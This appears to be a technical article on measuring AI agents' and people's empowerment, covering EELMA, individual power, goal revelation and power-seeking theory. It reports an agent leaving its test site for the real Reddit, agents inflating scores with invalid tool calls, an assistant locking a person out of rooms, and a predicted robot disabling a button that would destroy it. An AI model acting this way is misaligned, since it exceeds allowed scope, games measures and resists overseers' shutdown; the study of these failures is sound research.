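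Because the policy sets the action probabilities, the score can change while the world stays the same. In one test on a 4-by-4 grid with movable boxes, the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step before each move, and the estimated score fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. The capacity did not change, because the grid and the permitted moves were the same.

### Why rewording is harmless in principle

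Let O be the text describing the current state S, and O* the text describing the later state S*. Suppose the wording depends only on the state it describes, a reader can always work out the state from the text, and the agent responds to the state and not to the phrasing. Then the score computed from the text is exactly the same as the score computed from the hidden states.

The wording of the later text splits each later state into copies that occur in the same proportions whatever the agent did, just as the flickering lamp did in the maze. Ignoring that wording is therefore a free merge:

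I(A; O* | O) = I(A; S* | O).

The current text identifies S, and its wording tells nothing more about the action or its consequences. Conditioning on O therefore has the same effect as conditioning on S, and

I(A; O* | O) = I(A; S* | S). ∎

Rewording a state leaves capacity unchanged even if the agent responds to the phrasing, because capacity is a maximum over every way of choosing actions. Effective empowerment stays the same only if the agent ignores the phrasing. Suppose an agent sits at a working lamp switch, and the text describes it at random as "sitting" or "seated". If the agent flips the switch up when it reads one word and down when it reads the other, its effective empowerment is 1 bit given the state but 0 bits given the text, because the text determines the action.

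### When the text leaves out part of the state

If a reader cannot work out the state from the text, effective empowerment loses a guarantee that capacity has. Suppose an agent always presses the left button in room 1 and the right button in room 2, and is in each room half the time. A light shows which button it pressed. An observer who knows the room already knows the action, so the light adds no information and the score is 0 bits. For an observer whose text omits the room, the two actions are equally likely and the light reveals which one the agent took, so the score is 1 bit.

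Leaving the room out of the description has raised the score. This can't happen with true capacity because, by Capdepuy's inequality, knowing less about the starting state never raises the average. In this example the capacity is 1 bit whether or not the description includes the room, because the agent could always press either button.

If the light shows the room number instead, the buttons do nothing:

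| What the light shows | Effective empowerment, room known (bits) | Effective empowerment, room omitted (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button pressed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The room number | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the button and the light still match perfectly because the room determines both. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that mutual information under the agent's own policy cannot exceed the capacity. This bound holds for a given, known state, but it fails here because the text omits a part of the state that influences both the action and the result, as dusk did for the lamp on a timer.

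There is a limit to the rise. With R for the room and L for the light,

I(A; L) ≤ I(A; L, R) = I(A; R) + I(A; L | R).

Omitting the room can therefore raise the score by at most I(A; R), the information the room gives about the agent's action. This bound is 1 bit in both rows. These results follow from the definition, not from experiments by Song and colleagues.

The same effect explains why EELMA needs varied goals. The experimenters gave the agents many different goals and left those goals out of the data used to estimate the score. An agent that always made the best move towards one fixed goal would score 0 bits, however skilled it was, because its state would determine its action. When the goals vary and the data omit them, an equally skilled agent takes varied actions with predictable results. If a goal affects the world only through the agent's actions, this variation reflects real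 control, as in the first row of the table. But the score then depends on which goals the experimenters assign.

### Counting strings

The proof assumes the probabilities are known. In practice, a researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of runs, and then the wording matters a great deal.

The direct method counts how often each action in each state leads to each later state. Suppose an agent flips a working switch up and down equally often in 200 trials, so that the true score is 1 bit. If every starting description is unique, each one appears with only one action, so that action looks certain and the estimate is 0 bits. As with over-fine sensors, the estimate can also be too high. If the starting descriptions are identical but every result has its own wording, each result appears with only one action, and even a dead switch seems to give 1 bit.

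Song and colleagues tested this on two text games for which they knew the hidden states. In one, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes. In the other, it solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They told a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to reword each description using varied vocabulary. On the reworded text, direct counting estimated average empowerment at 0.011 bits in the grid world, where the true value was 0.134, and 0.082 bits in Hanoi, where it was 0.295.

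### How EELMA compares descriptions

EELMA replaces string comparison with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. A small network reduces each embedding to 32 numbers. Two more networks then learn to match a description of the current state with the later description from the same run, picked from a batch of 256. They learn this once without the action as an input and once with it.

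After training, each match score approximates how much more likely the later text is than usual, on a logarithmic scale. The difference between the two scores is then

log [P(O* | O, A) / P(O*)] − log [P(O* | O) / P(O*)] = log [P(O* | O, A) / P(O* | O)].

The difference between the two scores, averaged over the recorded runs, is the mutual information between action and later text, given the current text. For example, suppose 10 per cent of all descriptions mention an open gate, 50 per cent of those that follow the current description do, and all of them do if the agent then pushes the lever. The scores are 3.32 bits with the action and 2.32 without it, so this outcome contributes 1 bit. Because the networks only approximate these ratios, an estimate can fall below zero, although true mutual information cannot.

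The next table gives the root-mean-square error per state, in bits, relative to direct counting on the hidden states.

| Method | Text | Grid world | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| EELMA | Fixed format | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| Direct counting | Reworded | 0.302 | 0.438 |
| EELMA | Reworded | 0.048 | 0.127 |

By this test, rewording hardly affects EELMA, but its average on reworded text was far too low in Hanoi. It was 0.025 bits there against a true 0.295, which is worse than direct counting. In the grid world it was 0.155 bits, close to the true 0.134. If the average and the typical error weight the states in the same way, the typical error in Hanoi should be at least 0.27 bits. The error of 0.127 must therefore come from a different weighting or a different run.

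Song and colleagues describe EELMA's robustness as partial and attribute the poor Hanoi result to rewriting that preserved the state imperfectly. One rewritten description replaced disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 with "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". If a reader cannot work out the arrangement from the description, the proof does not apply.

They also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the empowerment of each state from a summary of the recorded moves. Its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. The prompt's scale alone could explain much of this error, because it ran from 0 to 10, with examples such as 3.25, while the true averages were below 0.3 bits.

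### The embedding as a chosen sensor

The choice of embedding model changed EELMA's accuracy even when the game and the rewording method stayed the same. On the reworded grid world, the error was 0.054 bits with E5-Small, 0.045 with the larger E5-Base and 0.034 with MiniLM, the smallest of the three. In a separate comparison, E5-Small gave an error of 0.107 bits as released and 0.056 after light additional training. Training collapsed when the researchers retrained the whole model or just its last two layers.

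An embedding works like a sensor, because texts with the same embedding count as the same reading. It applies to descriptions of both the current state and later states. Merging descriptions of later states can only lower the true score, but merging those of the current state can raise it, as in the two-room example. So one cannot tell in advance whether a coarser embedding will raise or lower the score.

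A good embedding would merge only what can be merged without loss. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* describes this ideal for agents that learn skills by maximising mutual information. It proves that a representation with just enough information to identify the skill merges two outcomes if, for each starting state, the probability of reaching one is the same multiple of the probability of reaching the other under every policy. This extends the likelihood-ratio condition for a lossless merge to all policies and starting states. In one small world, forcing two distinguishable outcomes to share a representation reduced empowerment from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to 0.

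The paper also tested learned representations on 64-by-64-pixel images of a simulated kitchen with added random noise. The representation varied roughly 1,000 times more with the original image than with the noise. Training can therefore produce a sensor that ignores irrelevant pixels, much as EELMA is meant to ignore irrelevant wording.

### Web pages and error messages

Outside simple games, nobody has a list of hidden states, so the text has to be used instead. Song and colleagues applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of copied websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. On three of the four sites, agents with higher EELMA scores tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings agree exactly. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices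 than on navigating the site. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly at its tasks on the copy of Reddit but had a fairly high empowerment score. In about 41 per cent of its runs it left the test site for outside pages, most often the real Reddit. It controlled which pages it saw, but those pages had nothing to do with its tasks.

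The text channel was even more misleading on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve customers by calling software tools. Song and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the airline tasks, the text-channel scores rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and matched the ranking by reward. In the retail tasks, smaller models scored higher. These models made up many different invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages. All three models passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the retail tasks, compared with 28 to 34 per cent of the airline tasks.

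These error messages depend on the agent's call as well as the state of the shop, so they are not harmless rewordings. Suppose an agent uses eight invalid calls equally often, each with its own error message, and none of them changes an order. The mutual information between the calls and the sensor reading is 3 bits if the sensor reads the messages, and 0 if it reads only the shop's order records. The 3 bits are real, but few people would call them power over the shop.

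However, simple measures of variety did worse than empowerment. Across the six combinations of τ-bench domain and model size, empowerment correlated with reward at 0.71, while the variety of states visited correlated at −0.71. Six points are too few for a firm conclusion, and they include the retail tasks where empowerment failed.

EELMA also identified a step that gave an agent access. On a version of WebArena's shop-administration site without automatic login, the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in, which GPT-4o did in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA's estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had few invalid examples.

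The newest model in these tests, o3, dates from April 2025, so the rankings do not describe current agents. The text games used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. The web tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5. Stronger models would probably make fewer invalid calls, which might remove the reversal in the retail tasks. They would still need a sensor that separates messages from orders.

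### Deciding which changes count

One remedy is to let the agent perceive everything but count only some of it when measuring empowerment. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Empowered Agents* with simulated agents that seek states of high empowerment. In a survival game similar to Minecraft, they counted only changes to the agent's inventory, and the agent learned to gather materials, make tools and build shelters. If they had also counted changes to its health, the agent could have raised its score by learning to harm itself.

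In another experiment by Ji and colleagues, a four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. The robot went to the middle of the arena when the measure included all 42 variables of the scene, and to the ball when it included only the ball's position. They conclude that the results are sensitive to how one represents the world.

Recorded behaviour can also hide options. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) adapted EELMA to robots with continuous movements and compared it with its own method. A baseline with the same pair of match scores was noisy and captured only coarse trends. The paper's own method searches for a policy with high empowerment instead of scoring the recorded one, but a penalty keeps that policy near the recorded actions. In one set of recordings, a robot near a ball almost always dribbled it.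 With a strong penalty, estimated empowerment dropped sharply at the ball, but it peaked there when the penalty was weaker.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) studies a coding assistant for which the state is the text of the program written so far. The method uses a language model's probability for each stretch of code to decide how much the assistant should write before the programmer takes over. Renaming a variable throughout a program does not change what the program does, but an unusual name may lead the language model to give the same code a lower probability. The assistant would then learn to stop earlier.

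## Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment: irrelevant switches and scrambled controls

Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to help programmers by raising their empowerment, without trying to work out what they want. Other researchers have built assistants on the same principle, which applies whatever the person's goals may be. Because such an assistant doesn't guess the person's goal, it cannot go wrong by guessing the wrong one.

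Raising one person's empowerment can lower another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes assistants that leave a bystander with fewer reachable states than if the assistant were absent. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, this happened in 27 to 56 per cent of the computer-generated environments tested. Even when there is only one person to help, raising that person's empowerment does not necessarily improve their chance of getting what they want.

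### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their alternative, individual power, starts from a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained. For each goal g, a model of the person's behaviour gives C(g), the probability that the person would attain g when pursuing it. (In the original version, goals that take longer to attain count for slightly less.) Individual power, in bits, is

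I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all goals g on the list.

A person who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of individual power, just as an agent that can reach k readings has log₂ k bits of empowerment. The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. If a person can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different goals, then each of the four goals can be attained with probability 1/2. This gives 1 bit if ζ = 1 but 0 bits if ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow ζ = 1. If no goal on the list can be attained, individual power is minus infinity.

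Individual power also depends on the person's skill. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. They choose correctly 53 per cent of the time with 19 options, but only 17 per cent with 100. If each option attains a different goal and ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives an individual power of 2.40 bits with 19 options, the highest for any menu length, and 1.50 bits with 100. Empowerment rises from 4.25 bits with 19 options to 6.64 with 100, so an assistant that maximised it would keep adding options.

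### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events, or how many bits an observer learns about the goal, on average, by watching what happens. They prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to events ≤ empowerment.

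Empowerment here is the version in which the person can react along the way and the output is the whole path through the world.

The floor comes from a guessing game. There are N equally likely goals, and no course of events attains two of them. An observer who doesn't know the goal guesses whichever one the person attained. If c is the average probability of attaining the goal pursued, the observer is right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem about guessing, converts this success rate into bits:

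floor = log₂ N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). With four goals and an average success rate of 0.8, events must reveal at least 0.96 of the 2 bits needed to identify the goal. If c is no better than the chance rate of 1/N, the floor is zero. When ζ = 1, c equals 2^I / N, so the floor rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person can attain every goal for certain.

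The middle inequality is the directed version of the data-processing inequality, as in the game with secret instructions. Its two sides are equal if the goal and the events so far determine what the person does. If the person also experiments at random, the actions also transmit information unrelated to the goal. The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's actual behaviour.

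Individual power can exceed empowerment, although the floor computed from individual power is never higher than empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step world where every outcome is a goal, a fully rational person's individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as their empowerment. A gap between the two numbers is therefore not meaningful on its own.

If a person can reliably attain many goals, an observer must be able to infer from events which one they are pursuing, and empowerment must be at least as high as the information that events carry about the goal. Neither guarantee holds in reverse. Empowerment can be high when events carry no information about the goal, and an observer may be able to infer the goal perfectly from events even if the person never attains it.

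### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a small deterministic world to prove the gap between empowerment and revelation. A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person wants to be in one of the rooms, and at each of three steps can try a door, flip a switch or wait. A robot decides in advance whether to connect the switches and lock the doors, or unlock the doors and disconnect the switches.

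If the switches work, the person can make one of seven flips or change nothing at each step, which gives eight distinguishable effects. Three steps allow 8³ = 512 different paths, so the person's empowerment is 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or never enter a room. That makes 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore connects the switches and locks the person out of every room.

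With the doors unlocked, the person can reach any of the four goals with certainty and has 2 bits of individual power. Events also reveal 2 bits about the goal. The other 1.70 bits of empowerment come from choices, such as waiting before going in, that a person who only wants to be in a room does not use. With the switches connected, a person who keeps trying the door they want follows the same path whatever the goal, so revelation is zero. They could use the switches to signal which room they want, which would raise revelation to 2 bits but leave them in the hall.

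The result depends on what the sensor reports. Empowerment in bits is:

| What the sensor reports | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 9.00 | 3.70 |
| Final state of the room and switches | 6.00 | 2.32 |
| Which goal the person reached, if any | 0 | 2.32 |

The scores in the second row come from counting the outcomes the person can reach in three steps. They can change at most three switches, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 arrangements. With the doors unlocked, they can end in one of four rooms or in the hall, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In the third row, all the switch arrangements count as the same reading, "no goal reached", so the board's score falls to zero. Each row's sensor is a coarser version of the one above it, so no score rises from one row to the next, as the theorem on merging requires, but the last merge still reverses the robot's choice.

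Building the sensor in the last row requires a list of which rooms are the goals, and individual power needs the same list. Without it, the problem gets worse as the number of switches or steps grows. With m switches, N goals and T steps, the whole-path scores are T log₂(m + 1) for the switches and log₂(NT + 1) for the doors. Even a single switch can outscore the doors, given enough steps. With four rooms, one switch scores 3 bits against the doors' 3.70 over three steps, but 5 bits against their 4.39 over five.

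### How often the measures agree

The switch board is a deliberately extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and the program drew each action's outcome probabilities at random. Any outcome could be the person's goal. The person knew the probabilities and always took the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted.

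The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Identifying one of five goals takes 2.32 bits, so events revealed less than a quarter of the information needed. Randomness in the outcomes accounted for 1.69 of the missing bits. Another 0.14 came from states where the same action was best for two or more goals, so an observer could not tell those goals apart.

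The same state ranked highest for both empowerment and revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and for both revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the results to a coin flip. When the top states differed, the gap was usually small. The state with the highest revelation ranked, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

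Individual power and the floor rank states identically in this simulation, because ζ = 1 and the floor rises with individual power. The reported rank correlation of 0.58 between empowerment and the floor is therefore also the correlation between empowerment and individual power. At that correlation, the two measures put a pair of states from the same environment in the same order about 79 per cent of the time.

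These conditions favour agreement between empowerment and revelation, because every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches, and the person always knows what each action does. The rank correlation between the two measures fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

### Scrambled controls

The second gap in the chain is between revelation and attainment. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and pursuing either one succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the same failure occurs whichever goal the person has. Success identifies the goal and failure gives no information about it, as in the channel with blanks, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

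Now suppose someone swaps the results of pursuing the first and second goals, while the person goes on acting as before. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the result, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of attaining the goal they pursue falls from 0.9 to 0. The floor drops from 0.53 bits to 0, and individual power with ζ = 1 drops from 0.85 bits to minus infinity.

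Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any number of equally likely goals and any permutation of them. The proof works like the one for renaming, with goals in place of actions. So no score computed from revelation alone can guarantee that people attain anything, and training an assistant to maximise revelation would not favour working controls over scrambled ones.

The same problem affects a score that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose for monitoring deployed systems. It uses interaction logs to calculate a lower bound on revelation from how often people attain the goal they pursue and how many goals, intended or not, are attained in an average course of events. If there are four goals, people attain theirs 80 per cent of the time and one goal is attained on average in each course of events, the lower bound is 0.96 bits. If people never attain their own goal but always attain one of the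 others, it is still 0.42 bits. Anyone reading the score must therefore also check that the success rate is above chance, here 25 per cent, and the logs must record which goal each person was pursuing.

### A remedy that watches the user

This theorem concerns goals and events. The corresponding fact for empowerment, which concerns actions and outcomes, appears in work on interfaces for people who cannot use ordinary controls. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) point out that randomly permuting the keys of a keyboard preserves the information that key presses carry about the typed characters, since each key still produces exactly one character. But the new layout would be much harder to use.

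Their remedy assumes that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. Someone at a scrambled keyboard hesitates and tries different keys, so the same situation leads to different commands. Reddy and colleagues therefore add a second term to the score:

I(state; command) + I(command; next state | state) = I(command; state and next state).

The first term on the left is high when the user's commands vary overall but are predictable in any given situation. If it measured only predictability, an interface could score well by frustrating users until they always gave the same command. The second term measures the user's influence on what happens next.

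Reddy and colleagues first tested the score on over 540,000 time steps of recordings of people using existing interfaces. The users typed with their eyes, operated a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. In four of five data sets, interfaces with higher scores tended to give better task results, and the average rank correlation was 0.43.

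One Lunar Lander data set at first gave a strong negative correlation. The assistant often ignored the player's commands in order to prevent a crash, which reduced the player's influence on the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game. The correlation became positive when the researchers used the state at the end of the game instead of the next state. Choosing between these states requires knowing when the user wants their commands to take effect. Reddy and colleagues call this requirement the main limit on the method's generality.

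They also used the score to train new interfaces. Twelve people steered a cursor towards targets with a mouse whose direction the computer had rotated by a fixed angle. The program had no information about the targets. It searched for the angle with the highest score, trying up to 30 angles per person for ten rounds each. In under 30 minutes, participants were reaching targets much faster than with random angles, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their performance.

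A rotation is a one-to-one change of commands, so every angle gives the user the same empowerment, apart from effects at the edge of the screen. The added term gave different angles different scores, but the search tended to settle close to either zero degrees, which is a normal mouse, or 180 degrees, which reverses every movement. Participants found the reversed mouse fairly easy because they could do the opposite of what they normally did, and they found angles near 90 degrees the hardest. The score is therefore higher for controls that people can learn easily, even if they differ from the controls people started with.

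On a seven-point scale, participants rated "I felt in control" at 4.9 on average with the trained interface and 4.1 with random interfaces, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did notice that the system improved over time.

In a final experiment, the first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures, which have no obvious layout. After 200 games of training, he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The interface had only eight adjustable numbers, the most in any of these experiments, so the experiments do not show whether the method works for complex controls.

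### Renaming and rewiring

Renaming the keys in a log file and rewiring the keyboard both reorder the rows of the channel's table, so neither changes its capacity. This is correct for the renaming, but a measure of power should arguably change after the rewiring, at least while the person is still used to the old layout. A score that uses only the table and does not depend on row order cannot distinguish the two cases. That requires further information about the actions, such as the person's habits or the effort each action takes.

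The natural defence of capacity is that a person who learns the new controls has lost nothing. Once they know which button does what, they can bring about everything they could before. To see what happens in the meantime, suppose two buttons lead to two rooms and someone crosses the wires. The next table shows how the scores change as the person gets better at remembering the new wiring:

| Chance of pressing the right button | Goal attained | Goal revelation (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
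|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |

Only attainment rises steadily. Empowerment, which describes what the person could do with full knowledge of the controls, stays the same throughout. Revelation falls to zero halfway through and then recovers, so an assistant that maximised it would at first treat the person's learning as a loss.

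Individual power with ζ = 1 and these two goals rises from minus infinity to 1 bit over the same period. It reflects the rewiring because the model of the person includes their mistakes. If the model assumed that the person already knew the new wiring, individual power would be 1 bit throughout, as empowerment is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that their approach, unlike the remedy in *First Contact*, needs no assumption about how erratically people behave. However, it does need one about how quickly they adapt.

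The same objection applies to the added term in Reddy and colleagues' score. Once someone has fully mastered a permuted keyboard, their commands in each situation are the old ones under new names, so the score returns to its old value. That seems right if the person has had time to practise. Participants improved over ten rounds with a fixed mouse angle, although with random angles they took longer and ended up worse than with trained angles.

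The harm a rewiring does therefore depends on how many mistakes the person can safely make while learning the new layout. A typist can practise on a new keyboard and only misspell some words. A driver whose brake and accelerator have been swapped may crash on the first mistake, even though the car's channel has the same capacity as before. If someone secretly rewired the controls at random every morning, the person could never learn the layout for good. Their first press each day would give them 0 bits of control, as with the lever that runs backwards on half of all days. An empowerment calculation includes this loss only if it treats the wiring as unknown.

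### Which action gets the good wire

Rewiring can also matter when everyone knows the wiring. Rauh and colleagues give two channels that differ only in which input is noisy. To illustrate, suppose a patient has two buttons for calling a carer, one for urgent help and one for a glass of water. The signal from one button always arrives correctly. The other button has a faulty wire, and one time in ten the carer receives the first button's signal instead. The patient makes both requests equally often.

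Swapping the wires only reorders the table's rows, so the capacity is the same either way: 0.763 bits, by the formula for the Z-channel. But suppose the right response is worth 2 points for an urgent request and 1 point for water. These are the payoffs that Lämmel and Shikhman (2019), in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, give for the example. If the urgent button has the faulty wire, the carer's best strategy earns

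½ × 0.9 × 2 + ½ × 1 × 1 = 1.40 points on average.

If the water button has it, the average is

½ × 1 × 2 + ½ × 0.9 × 1 = 1.45 points.

The carer knows the wiring in both cases and responds in the best possible way, so the difference does not come from confusion.

The Blackwell order, which rests on Blackwell's theorem, ranks one channel at least as high as another if it does at least as well in every decision problem. Renaming a channel's outputs doesn't change its place in this order. The order does not rank the two channels here, which differ by a swap of inputs. If water were worth 2 points and urgent help 1, the channel that now has the lower average would have the higher one, so neither channel does at least as well in every decision problem.

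The gap can be much larger than 0.05 points. In an example by Lämmel and Shikhman, a channel identifies one of three equally common inputs and confuses the other two with each other. Suppose the inputs are requests to the carer, two of which need different responses, worth 1 point each, while the third needs none. The carer earns 1/3 of a point on average if the channel confuses the two requests that need responses, and 2/3 if it confuses one of them with the third. The channel's capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

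Lämmel and Shikhman also identify conditions under which swapping inputs is harmless. If all requests are equally common, each has its own correct response, and every correct response has the same payoff, then the carer's average, like capacity, stays the same when inputs are swapped. With payoffs of 1 and 1, both versions of the two-button system give 0.95 points.

The defence of capacity still has some force here, because capacity is a better guide for people who are free to reassign their actions than for those with fixed habits or labels. A patient who can choose which button means "urgent" will pick the one with the good wire, tell the carer, and get 1.45 points with either channel. Claude Shannon's 1958 ordering of channels, which allows such recoding of inputs as well as processing of outputs, also ranks the two equally.

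### What a list of goals adds and costs

A list of goals fixes both failures described by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. Switches that serve no goal add nothing to individual power, and scrambled controls lower it until the person adapts to them. Heitzig and Potham also derive behaviour that an assistant maximising empowerment would have no reason to show. If a person gives the wrong command one time in ten and does not much mind waiting, their robot asks for confirmation once before it acts. It also commits in advance to how it will respond to commands, because people can pursue their goals better when they know what to expect. A less welcome prediction is that in most cases the robot would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, since a destroyed robot cannot help anyone.

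These predictions come from the mathematics of very small models. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot in a grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it did not know which square the person wanted to reach. But the list of goals contained every open square, so individual power mostly measured how many squares the person could reach. Empowerment with a location sensor would also rise when the door opened. The experiment shows that the method can produce helpful behaviour, but it does not show an advantage over empowerment.

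The main drawback is that someone has to write the list, and the result depends on how many goals it contains, though not on their names. On the switch board, a list of the four rooms gives 2 bits with the doors unlocked and minus infinity with the switches connected. If someone adds seven goals such as "this switch is on", connecting the switches gives log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, while unlocking the doors still gives 2. A robot that maximises individual power would then lock the doors too, which may be the right choice if the person cares about the switches.

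Splitting a goal has a similar effect. Suppose an assistant can open either the kitchen or both the study and the garden. If the list has one goal for each place, opening the kitchen gives 0 bits and opening the other two gives 1 bit. If the list instead has four kitchen goals, one for each dish the person could cook there, opening the kitchen gives 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the measure in this way when it includes more variations of some goals than of others, or makes some goals much broader.

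They suggest deriving the list of goals from the model of the world instead of writing it by hand. If no two paths lead to the same state, every state becomes a goal. Otherwise, every possible continuation of the current path becomes a goal. On the switch board, with three steps and no penalty for delay, a person can bring about 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 continuations with the switches connected, but only 28 with the doors unlocked. Individual power is then 9.19 bits for the switches and 4.81 bits for the doors, so an assistant that maximises it would again connect the switches, a choice that the original four goals had ruled out.

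It also makes the score depend on how finely the model divides the world. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected single states as goals partly because such a list would behave badly when someone refined the model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot that maximises individual power and has any influence over the list could raise its score by adding goals that people attain anyway, without enabling them to do anything new.

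## One small world scored by empowerment, average optimal value and reachable states

Measuring individual power requires a list of goals, and the result depends on who writes the list. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) avoids choosing particular goals by averaging over a very large range of them. In the paper, a goal is a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number. The optimal value V(s) is the largest total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s, where a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

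Average optimal value is the mean of V(s) over a distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues adjust it slightly and call the result POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, so the score does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. From here on, "average optimal value" means this adjusted version.

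A simpler alternative is to count the states the agent can reach. A state is reachable if some course of action leads to it with probability above zero.

Two penalties for side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal, build on the same ideas but require more to be specified in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, average over all states how much less reachable each one is than it would be from a baseline state. Besides the baseline, their measure requires a discount for states that take longer to reach and a weight for each state, which they set equal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, add up how much an action changes the agent's best attainable value for each of several auxiliary reward functions, compared with doing nothing.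 The designer must supply those reward functions, a discount rate, and a scale and weight for the penalty. In their grid worlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough. Both methods also usually require specifying which action counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing while driving on a winding road leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car would go unpenalized by that standard.

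### Two actions and two outcomes

Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to state A and the other to state B, and the agent then stays there permanently. The sensor reports the state. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

The agent can produce two readings at will, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. It can reach two states, not counting the one it starts in.

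To find the average optimal value, write r_A and r_B for the rewards in A and B. An agent that knows them goes to the better state and collects its reward at every later step, which gives

V(start) − R(start) = γ/(1 − γ) × max(r_A, r_B).

The factor in the definition of POWER cancels γ/(1 − γ), so the score is the average of the larger reward, whatever the discount rate. Both rewards are below x with probability x², and therefore

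average of max(r_A, r_B) = ∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 2/3.

The same calculation for k outcomes gives k/(k + 1). An agent with only one possible outcome scores 1/2.

### Renaming and rewiring

Renaming A and B changes none of the three scores, as long as the reward distribution is renamed too. Independent uniform rewards need no renaming, because every state has the same distribution. But suppose the reward is always 1 in A and 0 in B. A state that leads only to A then scores 1, but its score drops to 0 if we swap the names on the map and not in the list of rewards. Changing the units of an action without converting the power limit is the same kind of mistake.

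The choice of reward distribution affects the scores even when the names are consistent. A distribution that rewards only a dead end gives that dead end the highest possible score. Turner and colleagues therefore compare two states under every reassignment of the same rewards to the states of the world. They prove that if the first state's options include a copy of the second's, the first scores higher than the second in at least as many reassignments as it scores lower. Suppose one state leads to A or B, another leads only to C, and one of these three outcomes has a reward of 1 while the others have 0. The state with two options scores higher in two of the three cases.

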